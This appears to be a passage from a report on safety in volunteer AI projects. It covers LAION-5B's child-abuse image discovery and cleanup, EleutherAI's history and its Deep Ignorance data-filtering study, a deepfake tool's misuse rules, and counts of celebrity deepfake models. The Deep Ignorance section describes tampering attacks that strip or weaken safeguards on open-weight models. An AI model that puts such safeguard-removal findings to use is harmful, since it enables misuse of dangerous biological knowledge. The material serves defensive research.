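Stanford sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity whose staff may lawfully view such images and could rule out false matches. A classifier from Thorn, another child-safety organisation, flagged images that were not in PhotoDNA's database, and the Canadian centre checked those too.

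The study found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, the figure LAION also uses. A later passage in the 404 Media article mentions at least 2,000 confirmed entries, while the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, refers to "hundreds" of known images. The abstract of the report, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), distinguishes known images from new candidates that others later verified, which may explain the summary's lower number.

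The 2,218 unvalidated items were not cleared as harmless, and the search could not cover everything. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead but may have worked when someone downloaded the images to train a model. His informed guess, which he called a "gut feeling", was that the real total might be two to five times what he had found.

### Withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. In its statement that day, LAION (2023) said that it was acting out of caution and would republish the data once it was safe. It said it was already working with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds abuse images and has them taken down. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required it to delete the CSAM data immediately.

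LAION learnt of the study from a journalist one day before publication. It complained that Stanford should have told it first, as researchers who find a security flaw normally do. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION. The complaint is reasonable, because LAION needed only a day to take the files down and could have done so weeks earlier. However, LAION's case is weakened by its own failure to answer the user's report of August 2022 quickly.

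The clean-up took eight months. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) describes how it compared lists of fingerprints from three sources with its own records.

| Source of the list | Received in 2024 | Image fingerprints | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | February and March | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | March | 14 million | 1,129 |
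| Thiel at Stanford | April | 3,114 | 1,714 |

One of the Internet Watch Foundation's 18 matches came from a separate list of web addresses. LAION could check for matches without opening any links because it had already computed a fingerprint for each image in early 2023. It originally did this to stop anyone from taking over an old web address and putting a false picture into the training data.

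LAION reports that it removed 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008. The matches in the table add up to 2,861. Some links probably matched more than one list, but LAION does not explain the difference.

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and says this refutes claims that there were many thousands. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion. LAION compared exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone resizes or recompresses a picture, whereas PhotoDNA can recognise altered copies. Nearly half of Stanford's own fingerprints had no match, and no list contains images that investigators have never seen. LAION also argues that the 1,228 links beyond Stanford's 1,008 were very likely dead, but a link could be missing from the 1,008 because nobody had validated it.

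Thiel had warned that anyone could compare a corrected version of the dataset with the original, and that the missing entries would amount to a directory of abuse images. He therefore doubted that removing a few thousand links could repair the dataset. LAION responded by removing many other entries at the same time. The standard edition of Re-LAION-5B, released on 30 August 2024, leaves out about 65 million entries that had high unsafe scores and suspicious captions, so the 2,236 links are about one in 29,000 of the missing entries. A second edition, "research-safe", leaves out 176 million entries, including most of the pornography. The broader removals may also have caught some of the abuse images that exact matching missed.

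LAION now asks people to state their affiliation and agree to research use before downloading either edition. It still strongly advises against commercial use, although the licence, now Apache 2.0, still permits it.

The review also turned up a privacy problem. Human Rights Watch gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private details about children. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) reports that the dataset contained photographs of Brazilian and Australian children, many with names, ages and locations. LAION could confirm private details in only some of the 399 cases but removed every link that matched. Fingerprint lists of abuse images would not have found these pictures, because they were ordinary, legal family or school photographs.

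### Why volunteers could not do this alone

Most safety work in a volunteer project needs someone to look at the data. BigCode's volunteers inspected samples of code, and Open Assistant's read each other's messages. But 404 Media reports that viewing, searching for or possessing CSAM is a federal offence in the United States, even if done by accident. A volunteer who opens a suspicious link to check it may therefore break the law, but she cannot confirm a report without opening the link.

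The organisations that can check a dataset for illegal images have special legal standing. Canadian law makes exceptions for research. The Internet Watch Foundation has a written agreement with prosecutors in the United Kingdom. At Purdue University in Indiana, two researchers have police status and do this work in a guarded room with surveillance cameras. An informal group on a chat server cannot gain this kind of legal standing by recruiting more members.

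Access to the fingerprints is also limited. Stanford could use PhotoDNA because it already used it to screen its social media research, and LAION obtained its lists through formal cooperation with the two charities. The charities have good reason to be careful, since a list of addresses would lead offenders to the images. LAION suggests that experts could mix the real fingerprints with many irrelevant ones and share the result more widely. LAION has not shown that this would be safe, and the charities would have to agree.

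Filtering before training normally depends on a small group within the project, but filtering out illegal images also requires an outside partner. A volunteer project can still do most of the computing. LAION's tools could download all 5.85 billion images in a week with ten machines, and calculating an exact fingerprint for each image during the download would have added little work. But in 2022 LAION had no fingerprints of known illegal images to compare them with.

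Thiel believes that a child-safety organisation could have supplied this. He told Hendrix that with such help LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while building the dataset. That is optimistic, because he considered the industry's databases incomplete and organisations keep adding to them. But most of the images LAION removed in 2024 came from lists of the kind he meant, or from his own work with them. LAION's original filter, by contrast, relied partly on words for legal categories, such as being under age, which an image model cannot reliably recognise in a picture.

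### What withdrawal could not reach

LAION removed the files from its own site and from Hugging Face within a day. It could only ask people who had already downloaded them to delete or clean their copies. Researchers can clean their copies safely by removing everything that is missing from Re-LAION-5B, but nobody can check how many have done so. In December 2023, 404 Media found that many copies were still publicly available, including some on Hugging Face.

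Harmful images of minors remained available for about six years in a smaller dataset, NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training software to detect nudity. It had been available through a file-sharing site since June 2019. In *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset used for developing AI moderation tools*, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported in 2025 that nearly 680 of the images were known or suspected abuse images or other harmful pictures of minors. That rate, about one in a thousand, is far higher than any found in LAION-5B, although the centre used a broader definition and could inspect pictures by hand. It also found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The site removed the images after a notice from the centre.

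Trained models are harder to recall than datasets, and they can do more damage. Thiel estimated that there were probably thousands of models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them adapted to produce pornography. He knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used such models to make explicit pictures of schoolchildren. In TRT World's *AI image-generators conceal dangerous content of child exploitation*, Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre said of the original model that "we can't take that back" because so many people had it on their own computers.

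Stability AI said that another company, Runway, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, and that its own models were trained on a filtered part of the dataset. Stanford recommended that distributors withdraw models that were based on version 1.5 and lacked safety measures. Runway eventually removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face around the time that LAION published the cleaned data, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), but the adapted versions belonged to other people.

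It is uncertain how much the illegal images contributed to these models' abilities. The Stanford report says they probably had some influence, but that a model can also combine what it has learnt from legal pornography and ordinary pictures of children. If so, deleting 2,236 links stops further training on the abuse of those victims but does little to prevent new models from generating abuse images. Removing most of the pornography, as the research-safe edition does, should help more. A test announced in July 2026 may also make it easier for platforms to identify dangerous models. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* says it checks whether a model can generate such images without making it produce one.

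### Openness and screening

LAION defends publishing the dataset by arguing that anyone can inspect an open dataset and report its problems. Thiel agrees that he could not have done the study if the dataset had not been public, and he suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees. But he thinks a dataset scraped from the whole web should have stayed in a research setting until someone had examined it much more rigorously.

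Openness made the discovery possible, but it does not explain why LAION published the dataset first and compared the links with expert lists two years later. If LAION had made that comparison in 2022, outsiders could still have examined the dataset and found whatever the lists had missed. Openness would be a convincing defence if screening had not been feasible at the time. LAION has not said that a child-safety organisation refused a request for help before the release, and Thiel saw no sign that it had consulted one.

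Companies with closed data show that screening before training is possible, at least with their resources. Amazon compared its training data with fingerprints of known abuse images and reported hundreds of thousands of suspected items in 2025, according to NewsX's *How Did Amazon Detect So Much Child Sexual Abuse Material In Its AI training data*. Amazon says it removed them before training and deliberately over-reports. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic also scan their data. But American child-protection officials complained that they could do little with Amazon's reports, because the company did not reveal where the images came from. Stanford could pass on the exact web addresses, since LAION had published them. This is probably the best argument for open data here, because it helped investigators get the images taken off the web as well as out of a dataset.

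*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers of image models have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so it is hard to tell how many still use LAION's. The scandal may have contributed to this caution, but copyright lawsuits are an equally likely reason. LAION won one such case in Germany. *German Court Says LAION Didn't Violate Copyrights* reports that the court held that pairing publicly available images with text for training did not infringe copyright. The ruling did not concern illegal images. In 2023, 404 Media found no precedent on who is responsible when a scraping tool gathers such images, and it was unclear how American law would treat a list of links to them.

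LAION has argued that responsibility lies with whoever hosts the picture. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) recounts that when someone found their medical records through LAION-5B, one of the dataset's developers replied that LAION was "not hosting any of these images". The hosting site can do more than LAION, because it can delete the picture. But LAION chose which links to include, and it could remove one with very little effort once it knew about the problem.

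Later projects have more help available. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) describes an open image dataset whose developers cited the LAION case and checked their data against several commercial screening services. In November 2026, after testing with partners, OpenAI (2026) published documentation for a classifier that detects CSAM in images. A classifier can flag images that are not on any list of known CSAM, which would be valuable to a small project if OpenAI gave it access. The volunteers would still need an authorised organisation to check the flagged images, or would have to delete them all unseen and accept losing some harmless ones.

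## Safety research in EleutherAI

EleutherAI, the research group behind The Pile, worked with a government institute to study whether a language model trained without text on a dangerous subject still lacks that knowledge after strangers download and alter the model. LAION had faced a related problem with images and had to ask outside experts which of them were illegal. The EleutherAI study appeared in 2025, five years after the group started as a chat server whose members shared an interest in safety but had no one assigned to work on it.

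### A server without formal members

According to EleutherAI, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded the group in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's unreleased GPT-3. They first called it LibreAI. According to the group's retrospective (EleutherAI, 2021), members could suggest and vote on new names, but few voted, and Leahy then announced that "we've decided" on one of the suggestions, EleutherAI.

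*EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes a group with no formal membership. Anyone could join the server, and people were members if they considered themselves members. Everyone could read every channel except a few private ones for administration and moderation. BigScience and LAION were less open, since outsiders could not read BigScience's chat and LAION did much of its research on a second, private server.

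A project began when someone wanted to answer a question or build something. That person usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers, and could ask for a share of the group's donated computing once they had a clear plan. A member could therefore start studying whether language models deceive people without anyone's approval, though she needed the core team's help if the work required many processors. Nobody could tell her to do the study or make her collaborators finish it. Phang and colleagues report that volunteers often lost interest, delivered work late or never delivered it.

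Early in 2022, three EleutherAI members developed the "tuned lens", a method for reading a language model's provisional predictions while it is still processing a text. The work stalled after one of them started a company and the others were busy. Nora Belrose later picked it up and expanded it into several projects, including one on detecting deceptive behaviour. She could do so because the work was open to anyone, but the group had no way to ensure that someone would continue it.

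Openness also made it harder to contain dangerous information. Phang and colleagues write that the group thought carefully before releasing major models but could not examine every conversation as carefully, so it relied on community norms. If a newcomer explains in a public channel how to misuse a model, others may read it before a moderator arrives.

### The case for releasing large models

The group's main project was to build and publish a model like GPT-3, and people repeatedly raised safety concerns about this. EleutherAI responded in a 2021 post titled *Why Release a Large Language Model?* InfoQ (2021) names Leahy as the post's author, although it refers to him in the third person.

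Leahy mainly argued that safety researchers need access to large models. Interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model produces its answers, requires the weights, and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so he was confident that people could safely study models of that size before more dangerous ones arrived. He added that the group would not release "a truly unprecedentedly large model", and gave the example of one quadrillion parameters, about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3. The group could not have built a model that large, and Leahy did not say what size between the two would be too large to release.

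Researchers were slow to take up some of what EleutherAI offered. After releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters, in February 2022, the group promised to share partly trained versions with anyone who asked, but by early 2023 it had received no serious requests. The group designed its Pythia models for studying how models change during training. Researchers took these up faster, and two papers had cited them within a week of their release in December 2022.

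Leahy also argued that OpenAI did more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 when it published its paper, because the paper showed how simple such a model is to build. In his view, well-funded groups would copy the model whatever EleutherAI did, and the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would probably cause more than 99% of the harm. He gave no data for either percentage.

Leahy's prediction that others would build such models was right. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely available language model when it came out, but by the end of 2022 it was tied for sixth. This evidence is only partly independent, since EleutherAI members also worked on BLOOM and so helped bring about what Leahy considered inevitable. His claim about bad actors looks weaker after the release of Stable Diffusion. People apparently used versions of it to make explicit pictures of schoolchildren, and they did not need the money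 or skill to train an image model because they could download one.

Finally, Leahy rejected the idea that delaying language models would protect public debate from disinformation. He compared them to Photoshop, which nobody had banned for making it easier to fake pictures, and called companies' paid access "security theatre". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, written about the earlier model GPT-2, had already questioned both the Photoshop comparison and the assumption that access to AI is always good. Leahy is right that restricting one model does little about troll farms, but a language model, unlike Photoshop, can write thousands of different messages by itself.

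Belrose, who favours openness, describes two objections common among safety researchers. The first, which Leahy discussed at length, is that open models may fall into the wrong hands. The second is that publishing models and results speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Leahy barely addressed the second, although it matters more to someone who fears future systems than to someone worried about GPT-3.

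Leahy also left much of the safety work to people outside the group. He told VentureBeat that problems such as bias would "arise naturally" if companies used the models without wider investigation, and that he hoped academics would carry it out.

### Who decided on release

In his post, Leahy refers to extensive discussion but does not mention a vote or name anyone who made the decision. He also warns that the post does not cover the beliefs of all members.

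The group had promised months earlier to publish its largest model. In January 2021, Stella Biderman, who later led the organisation, announced that the cloud company CoreWeave would supply the processors for a model on the scale of GPT-3. Neither side paid the other. In return for the processors, the group would thank CoreWeave publicly, try to make a smaller version that was easier to run, and publish the weights for anyone to use. Biderman noted that the group had already planned to publish them. But after the deal, members who changed their minds would have had to break a promise to CoreWeave.

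The group started training GPT-NeoX-20B in late 2021 by something close to lazy consensus. The team completed its technical checks and began "without any dissenting responses at the time". In its haste, it had forgotten to provide enough storage for the model's intermediate versions. Members had to clear space by hand, and more than once they forgot, which crashed the run and left them to repair the damage.

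When the group announced the finished model in early February 2022, it promised to release the weights a week later. Members spent that week writing documentation and running benchmarks, and they felt bound by the date "whether we were ready or not". A member who found a serious danger would have had to persuade colleagues to break a public commitment. Customers could already use the model through goose.ai, a service from CoreWeave and Anlatan.

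### From volunteers to paid staff

After the release, several leaders left for other jobs, and activity on the server fell. Leahy and Black founded Conjecture, a company working on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and Gao joined OpenAI. The group had treated alignment as one of its main purposes, but these departures left it poorly placed to do alignment research other than interpretability.

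Leahy had concluded that people won't do boring work unless someone pays them. He also wanted to be able to stop employees from sharing dangerous information, which was impractical on an open server. Biderman reached a similar conclusion about pay, because the group was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing.

Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning a non-profit research institute, which EleutherAI set up in early 2023. TechCrunch's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* also lists the cloud company Lambda Labs and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub, as backers. She told TechCrunch that a full-time staff could take on longer and more involved projects than volunteers could.

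The change also clarified who was in charge. Leahy announced that he was handing "full control and responsibility" to trusted friends, which suggests that a few people had held the final say even when there was no formal hierarchy. EleutherAI named Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit to run the institute, guided by a board that included Leahy and the academic Colin Raffel. By then, more than 20 regular contributors were working full-time on research. The server stayed open, and outsiders could still start or join projects, but they had no vote on the board.

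By November 2026, the institute had 15 full-time and part-time staff, who worked with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, so paid staff probably make up most of its regular contributors. The institute now asks people who want to learn about AI research to mainly observe, but its mentored *Summer of Open AI Research* programme lets people with little experience join projects, including some on safety.

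Safety is now one of the institute's three areas of work, and the interpretability team's responsibilities include safeguards for open-weight models. The institute also joined Hugging Face and Stability AI in commissioning a security audit of safetensors, a file format for model weights. Leaders can now assign work like this to an employee, but they still have to find the money for it.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter works

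*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether filtering text before training can keep dangerous biological knowledge out of a model. The idea was Biderman's. Three of the ten authors were from EleutherAI and seven from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. CoreWeave donated the processors for developing the filter, and a fellowship partly supported Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering and training. The study therefore shows what a community can do with expert partners and free hardware, but provides little evidence of what unpaid volunteers could do alone.

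The team tested its models with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous knowledge. Testing this instead of knowledge of how to make a weapon allowed the team to publish its methods and models.

The filter has two stages.

1. **Word list.** A language model from Meta picked out key terms from 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of WMDP had collected. The final list had about 6,000 terms. A simple program searched more than 400 million documents and kept every document that contained fewer than two of them, which was about 91%.
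2. **Classifier.** A small language model, ModernBERT-Large, examined the remaining documents. It had learnt from 198,184 labelled examples to tell papers on the target subjects from ordinary biology and other text. It gave each document a probability of being unsafe, and the team removed those above a threshold.

The word list would not flag a news report that mentions one pathogen. A textbook chapter on food poisoning might contain several listed terms and go to the classifier, which should label it as ordinary biology. The team preferred to delete too much rather than too little, so it set the usual threshold at just over 1%. With a threshold of 50%, the filter removed only 0.94% of documents from the main phase of training.

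All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and the same design as one of the Pythia models. In the main phase they trained on 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of general text, and in the final phase on 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. The "strong" filter used only the word list and removed every document with two or more terms. The "weak" filter did the same in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, which kept nearly half of the documents that the word list alone would have removed. Filtered models repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same amount.

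Filtering needed little compute. Applying both stages throughout added 0.83% to the compute used to train one model, and the weak filter added 0.61%. Generating examples for the classifier accounted for about half of the 0.83%. A project that reused the finished classifier on a similar amount of text would need only about 0.25%.

### What the filtered models knew

The team tested biological knowledge in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the model saw all four answers, and the team left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In the separate-answer test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others, which made it harder to guess by comparing them. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test. The last column shows the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

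| Filter | Removed, main phase | Removed, final phase | Multiple choice | Separate answers | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

*Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account on EleutherAI's blog, describes the best results as close to random chance. That is true of the separate-answer test, but on multiple choice the weak filter removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests. This may explain some of the remaining advantage, but the filtered models may also have kept some of the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove.

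The tests detected no large loss of general ability. The higher average of the model trained with the weak filter comes almost entirely from one test, guessing the last word of a passage, on which it scored 54.1% compared with 47.1% for the unfiltered model. Removing biology papers is unlikely to have made a model much better at reading stories, so a difference of a point or two between the averages probably means little. The tests could still miss a smaller loss in a specialised field, for example in a model meant to help doctors with infectious diseases.

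The team also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing when a text concerns a forbidden subject. The two methods worked about equally well as long as nobody altered the weights. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple choice, and filtering slightly better when answers were evaluated separately.

Models trained on filtered data resisted deliberate tampering for more than ten times as long as those with safeguards added after training. Their scores rose under the longest attack but stayed below the unfiltered model's. Further training on harmless text undid circuit breaking but did not affect the filtered models. This matters for volunteer projects because many people adapt open-weight models without intending to remove a safeguard.

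### Limits of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues concede that the longest attack was not large in absolute terms. Anyone able to tamper with a model could continue for longer at little extra cost. They think getting good data would be harder, since the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble. That expense protects against people with few resources, but a government laboratory might already have the data and experts it needs.

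A filtered model can also use information provided in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered poorly from memory, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking helped, although no combination of defences withstood every combined attack. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the person would need help to understand it.

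Teaching the models false biology did not improve on filtering. The team had a language model rewrite the papers to include errors, then added the rewritten versions to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology made them more familiar with the subject.

Filtering also seems to work less well against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method that includes filtering out harmful text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, models trained on such filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate than those trained on unfiltered data. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, proposes research on whether models become safer if they see some harmful text and learn to reason about it.

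O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering removes knowledge better than it removes tendencies. Precise scientific facts come from few documents, while a model can pick up rudeness from almost anywhere. This is plausible but untested as a general rule. If it is right, Open Assistant could not have replaced its volunteers' judgements about hate speech with a word list.

The experiments were also limited to text-only models that were small by 2025 standards and had no training as chat assistants. The unfiltered model knew only a modest amount of the relevant biology, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on a much more capable model that can infer missing facts. The team also took its definition of unwanted knowledge from an existing test. A project that wanted to filter chemistry or computer security would first have to decide which knowledge to remove, and people who need that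 knowledge for legitimate work would probably object.

### Adoption after 2025

It is unclear whether any other volunteer project has adopted a filter like this one. Filtering adds little to the cost of training a model, but it is an option only for people who train one from scratch. A 2026 grant proposal on the funding website Manifund budgets about $30,000 for the computing to train a three-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. At the same rate, each *Deep Ignorance* model would cost very roughly $75,000, and the filter about $600. Most hobbyists adapt existing models, and they cannot remove text that those models were trained on.

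Several AI companies also report filtering their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. EleutherAI attributes this to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits. It published its own code and models but, despite its usual preference for openness, withheld the documents that the filter had removed.

Researchers still regard the filters as unfinished. *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, a 2026 call for proposals from the AI company Thinking Machines, lists detecting hazardous training data as an open problem and cites *Deep Ignorance*. It is hard to predict what a model will learn from any one document, and few people have the expertise to label examples. A volunteer project with biologists among its members could contribute useful labels, but it would have to trust them with a collection of the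 most worrying texts.

EleutherAI now runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The accelerator may help other developers use such methods. O'Brien is building Geodesic Research, a new laboratory for safety research that needs a lot of computing power. EleutherAI has paid staff, but it can still lose people to new organisations, as it did in 2022.

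Marin, an open lab based at Stanford University, gives outsiders a more formal way to take part. People propose its experiments publicly on GitHub, where others review them. A volunteer could in principle propose training a model on filtered data, or object to the data in someone else's experiment. The discussion would stay attached to the proposal, so objections would be easier to find than in EleutherAI's chat archive. Someone still has to propose the experiment, though, and whoever controls the processors has to agree to run it. It is not clear whether any safety work has entered Marin this way. O'Brien recommends its papers to safety researchers who want to keep up with how developers train models, but that doesn't mean the papers are about safety.

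## Misuse rules in a face-swapping project and in AI Horde

Users of a face-swapping tool supply the pictures of the person they want to imitate, so filtering training data, as EleutherAI did, would not help. The developers of one such tool tried to discourage abuse by publishing rules and refusing to help people who broke them. AI Horde, which generates images and text on volunteers' computers, could go further because every request passes through a server the project runs.

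### The face-swapping project

In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied an open-source tool for making deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. They do not name the tool. Its original leader copied the algorithm from a post by an anonymous Reddit user, and later leaders rewrote the code and released it under the GPL. The project accepted donations but had no company behind it. Existing leaders gave administrative rights to people who had contributed code or made high-quality deepfakes, and each leader had broad discretion over development and moderation.

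The researchers interviewed 11 people, including developers, moderators, and hobbyist and professional users. They were mostly from the United States and Europe, and the most common age group was 35 to 44. They volunteered after a leader posted an invitation in the project's chat. The researchers chose this project because it was unusually willing to take a public position on ethics. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how fairly conscientious developers justify making such a tool, but people who used it for abuse had little reason to come forward. All the participants were men, although a 2019 count cited in the study found that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, nearly all of it depicting famous women.

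### The belief that users must be free

The leaders said their licence left them almost no control. One explained that people can use free software for anything, and "we can't do anything about that". He had helped choose the licence. By the time of the interviews, changing it would have required the consent of many past contributors, some of them anonymous.

The GPL prevents the leaders from forbidding particular uses, but doesn't oblige them to make every use easy. They could have included a filter that rejects pornographic material, as long as they let other people change the code. They discussed such a filter, as well as a watermark to identify videos as fake, but decided against both, though the licence didn't require them to.

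Their practical reasons were better. They expected someone to remove any restriction, and users to then move to a fork without the project's ethical rules or moderation. One skilled person can remove a restriction for everyone else, so it doesn't help much that most users couldn't do it themselves. But the people most likely to leave for such a fork are those the project already bans for asking for help with pornography, so its moderators would lose little influence over them. Whoever ran the fork would also have to keep it up to date.

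One interviewee thought restrictions would stop a lot of people, because those who want abusive pornography usually have little interest in how the software works. Nobody tested whether he or the leaders were right. Widder and colleagues suggest studying how long such restrictions last and what effect they have.

Some participants also objected on principle that forced restrictions would invade users' systems. This objection is reasonable for software that secretly reports on its users, but much weaker for a filter that people know about before they install the program, since they can choose not to install it.

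### The belief that deepfakes would come anyway

Many interviewees thought that stopping their own work would at most delay the technology. One leader said that the people who had likely used the project to try to influence an election would otherwise have found another app. Connor Leahy had made much the same argument for EleutherAI's plan to release a large language model.

The interviewees were right that the algorithm had spread before their project existed and that deleting their code would not remove other people's copies. Deepfakes would therefore exist without the project, but the amount of harm also depends on how many people can make them and how convincing they look, and the developers were working to increase both. One of them said he wanted to make a difficult area of computer science "as accessible as possible for people".

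It is hard to hold both views. If the project gave the technology to people who could not otherwise have used it, some of them probably used it for abuse. If those people would have found an equally good tool elsewhere, the project deserves little credit for its artistic and educational uses, just as it deserves little blame for the harmful ones. Every competing developer can also argue that people would find another tool, so each can point to the others as a reason to continue. Coraline Ada Ehmke, in a talk about the study, asks whether such justifications are "comforting fictions".

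Several interviewees also compared the software to paint or Photoshop and said that only the user was to blame for misuse. Yet some of them believed that the effort of making a good deepfake deterred people with bad intentions, which implies that a tool's design affects how people use it. The leaders argued that seeing more deepfakes would teach the public to distrust video. That may help with faked political speeches, but it does little for a woman whose face appears in pornography, because the video can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

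### Refusing to help

The leaders stated on the project's GitHub page that the software was for ethical uses and that they would not support non-consensual or illegal ones. The chat server, the message board and the GitHub page all had a "safe for work" rule. Discussing sexual content on the chat server could lead to an immediate ban. One leader said he did not object to pornography itself, but the project refused all requests for help with it because he did not want to work out in each case whether the person depicted had consented.

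This suits a volunteer project because nobody needs permission to withhold unpaid help. It also makes the software less useful to a beginner who gets stuck. But it only affects people who ask for help and reveal what they are making, and a leader acknowledged that abusers "are not going to tell us".

The leaders did sometimes find out about misuse in other ways. One of them noticed pornographic uses in crash reports. This gave him the information he needed to enforce the rules, but he tried not to read those details and used the reports to improve the software. He conceded that someone could argue he should ban the users.

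The project probably did not withhold features as a way to prevent abuse. A minor contributor guessed that the leaders deliberately kept the program difficult to use to deter people with bad intentions. No leader confirmed this, and their stated aims of wider access and greater realism suggest the opposite.

Outside pressure had a clearer effect. Google had removed the project from its search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and Discord had banned some of its members. One leader said the public statements were a response to these actions. He also removed pornographic images from old discussions, and adopted a code of conduct as GitHub's condition for lifting the login requirement. The platforms could restrict the project's access to users, but the project had no similar power over the people who downloaded its software.

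Projects did not all face the same pressure. The leaders complained that a rival whose GitHub page linked to a pornographic website had apparently faced no such restrictions. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) also contrasts a face-swapping repository that was still on GitHub in October 2023 with other models that GitHub quickly removed after users reported them. If platforms punish a project more than its worse-behaved competitors, its leaders may doubt that good behaviour is worth the effort.

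### Deepfake models by the end of 2024

Text-to-image software has since given people another way to make deepfakes. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted models adapted to depict a particular person. Most were LoRA files, small add-ons that teach an existing image model something new without changing its original weights. Some makers reported using only 20 pictures, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

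The researchers began with Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, and collected every model that its maker had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, which were downloaded 14,908,183 times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Despite the tag, some depicted little-known people, including an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

They then examined 15,349 models from the Stable Diffusion and Flux families on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out models with very few downloads, read the names and descriptions of the rest, and labelled those meant to depict an identifiable person.

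| Site and family | Models examined | Deepfake models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
| Hugging Face, Flux | 1,286 | 186 | 14.5% |
| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Civitai, Flux | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |

About 96% of these deepfake models depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. For ethical reasons, they did not generate images, so they could not measure how many of the models produce sexual ones. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and far fewer had an explicit tag, but makers had reason to avoid such tags. Downloads are also a poor guide to the number of victims, because one person may download many models and one model can produce any number of images. The count leaves out models that people shared privately or not at all.

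The figures are relevant to the claim that individual developers make no difference. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Flux probably contributed to the increase, although without it another company might soon have released a similar model. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded "Celebrity" models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Money was probably not the main motive, since all these models together had earned about $1,500 in tips.

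Hawkins and colleagues found that the sites' rules had gaps at the time. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people in it, but appeared to wait for complaints before acting. Civitai banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people from its pages without clearly banning models that could make them. It enforced its rules on content involving children more actively. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and the researchers found no model designed for realistic pictures of minors. Hawkins worked for Google DeepMind, which develops closed image generators, but readers can check most of the results against public data.

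These numbers show that a project can achieve little by refusing to help would-be abusers once they can download a finished model of their victim and no longer need help. They do not measure the harm done by the face-swapping project, which used a different technique.

### How AI Horde handles a request

One participant in the deepfake study pointed out that companies could filter images in apps that ran on servers they controlled. He doubted that an open-source project could do the same without a server. AI Horde is an open-source project that has a server, although volunteers do the generating on their own machines.

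1. **Submission.** A user sends a description of the picture and chooses a model.
2. **Validation.** The server checks the request and splits it into jobs, one for each image.
3. **Queue.** The jobs wait in order of priority.
4. **Generation.** A volunteer's computer, called a worker, asks the server for a job and makes the picture. The volunteer receives no information about who requested it.
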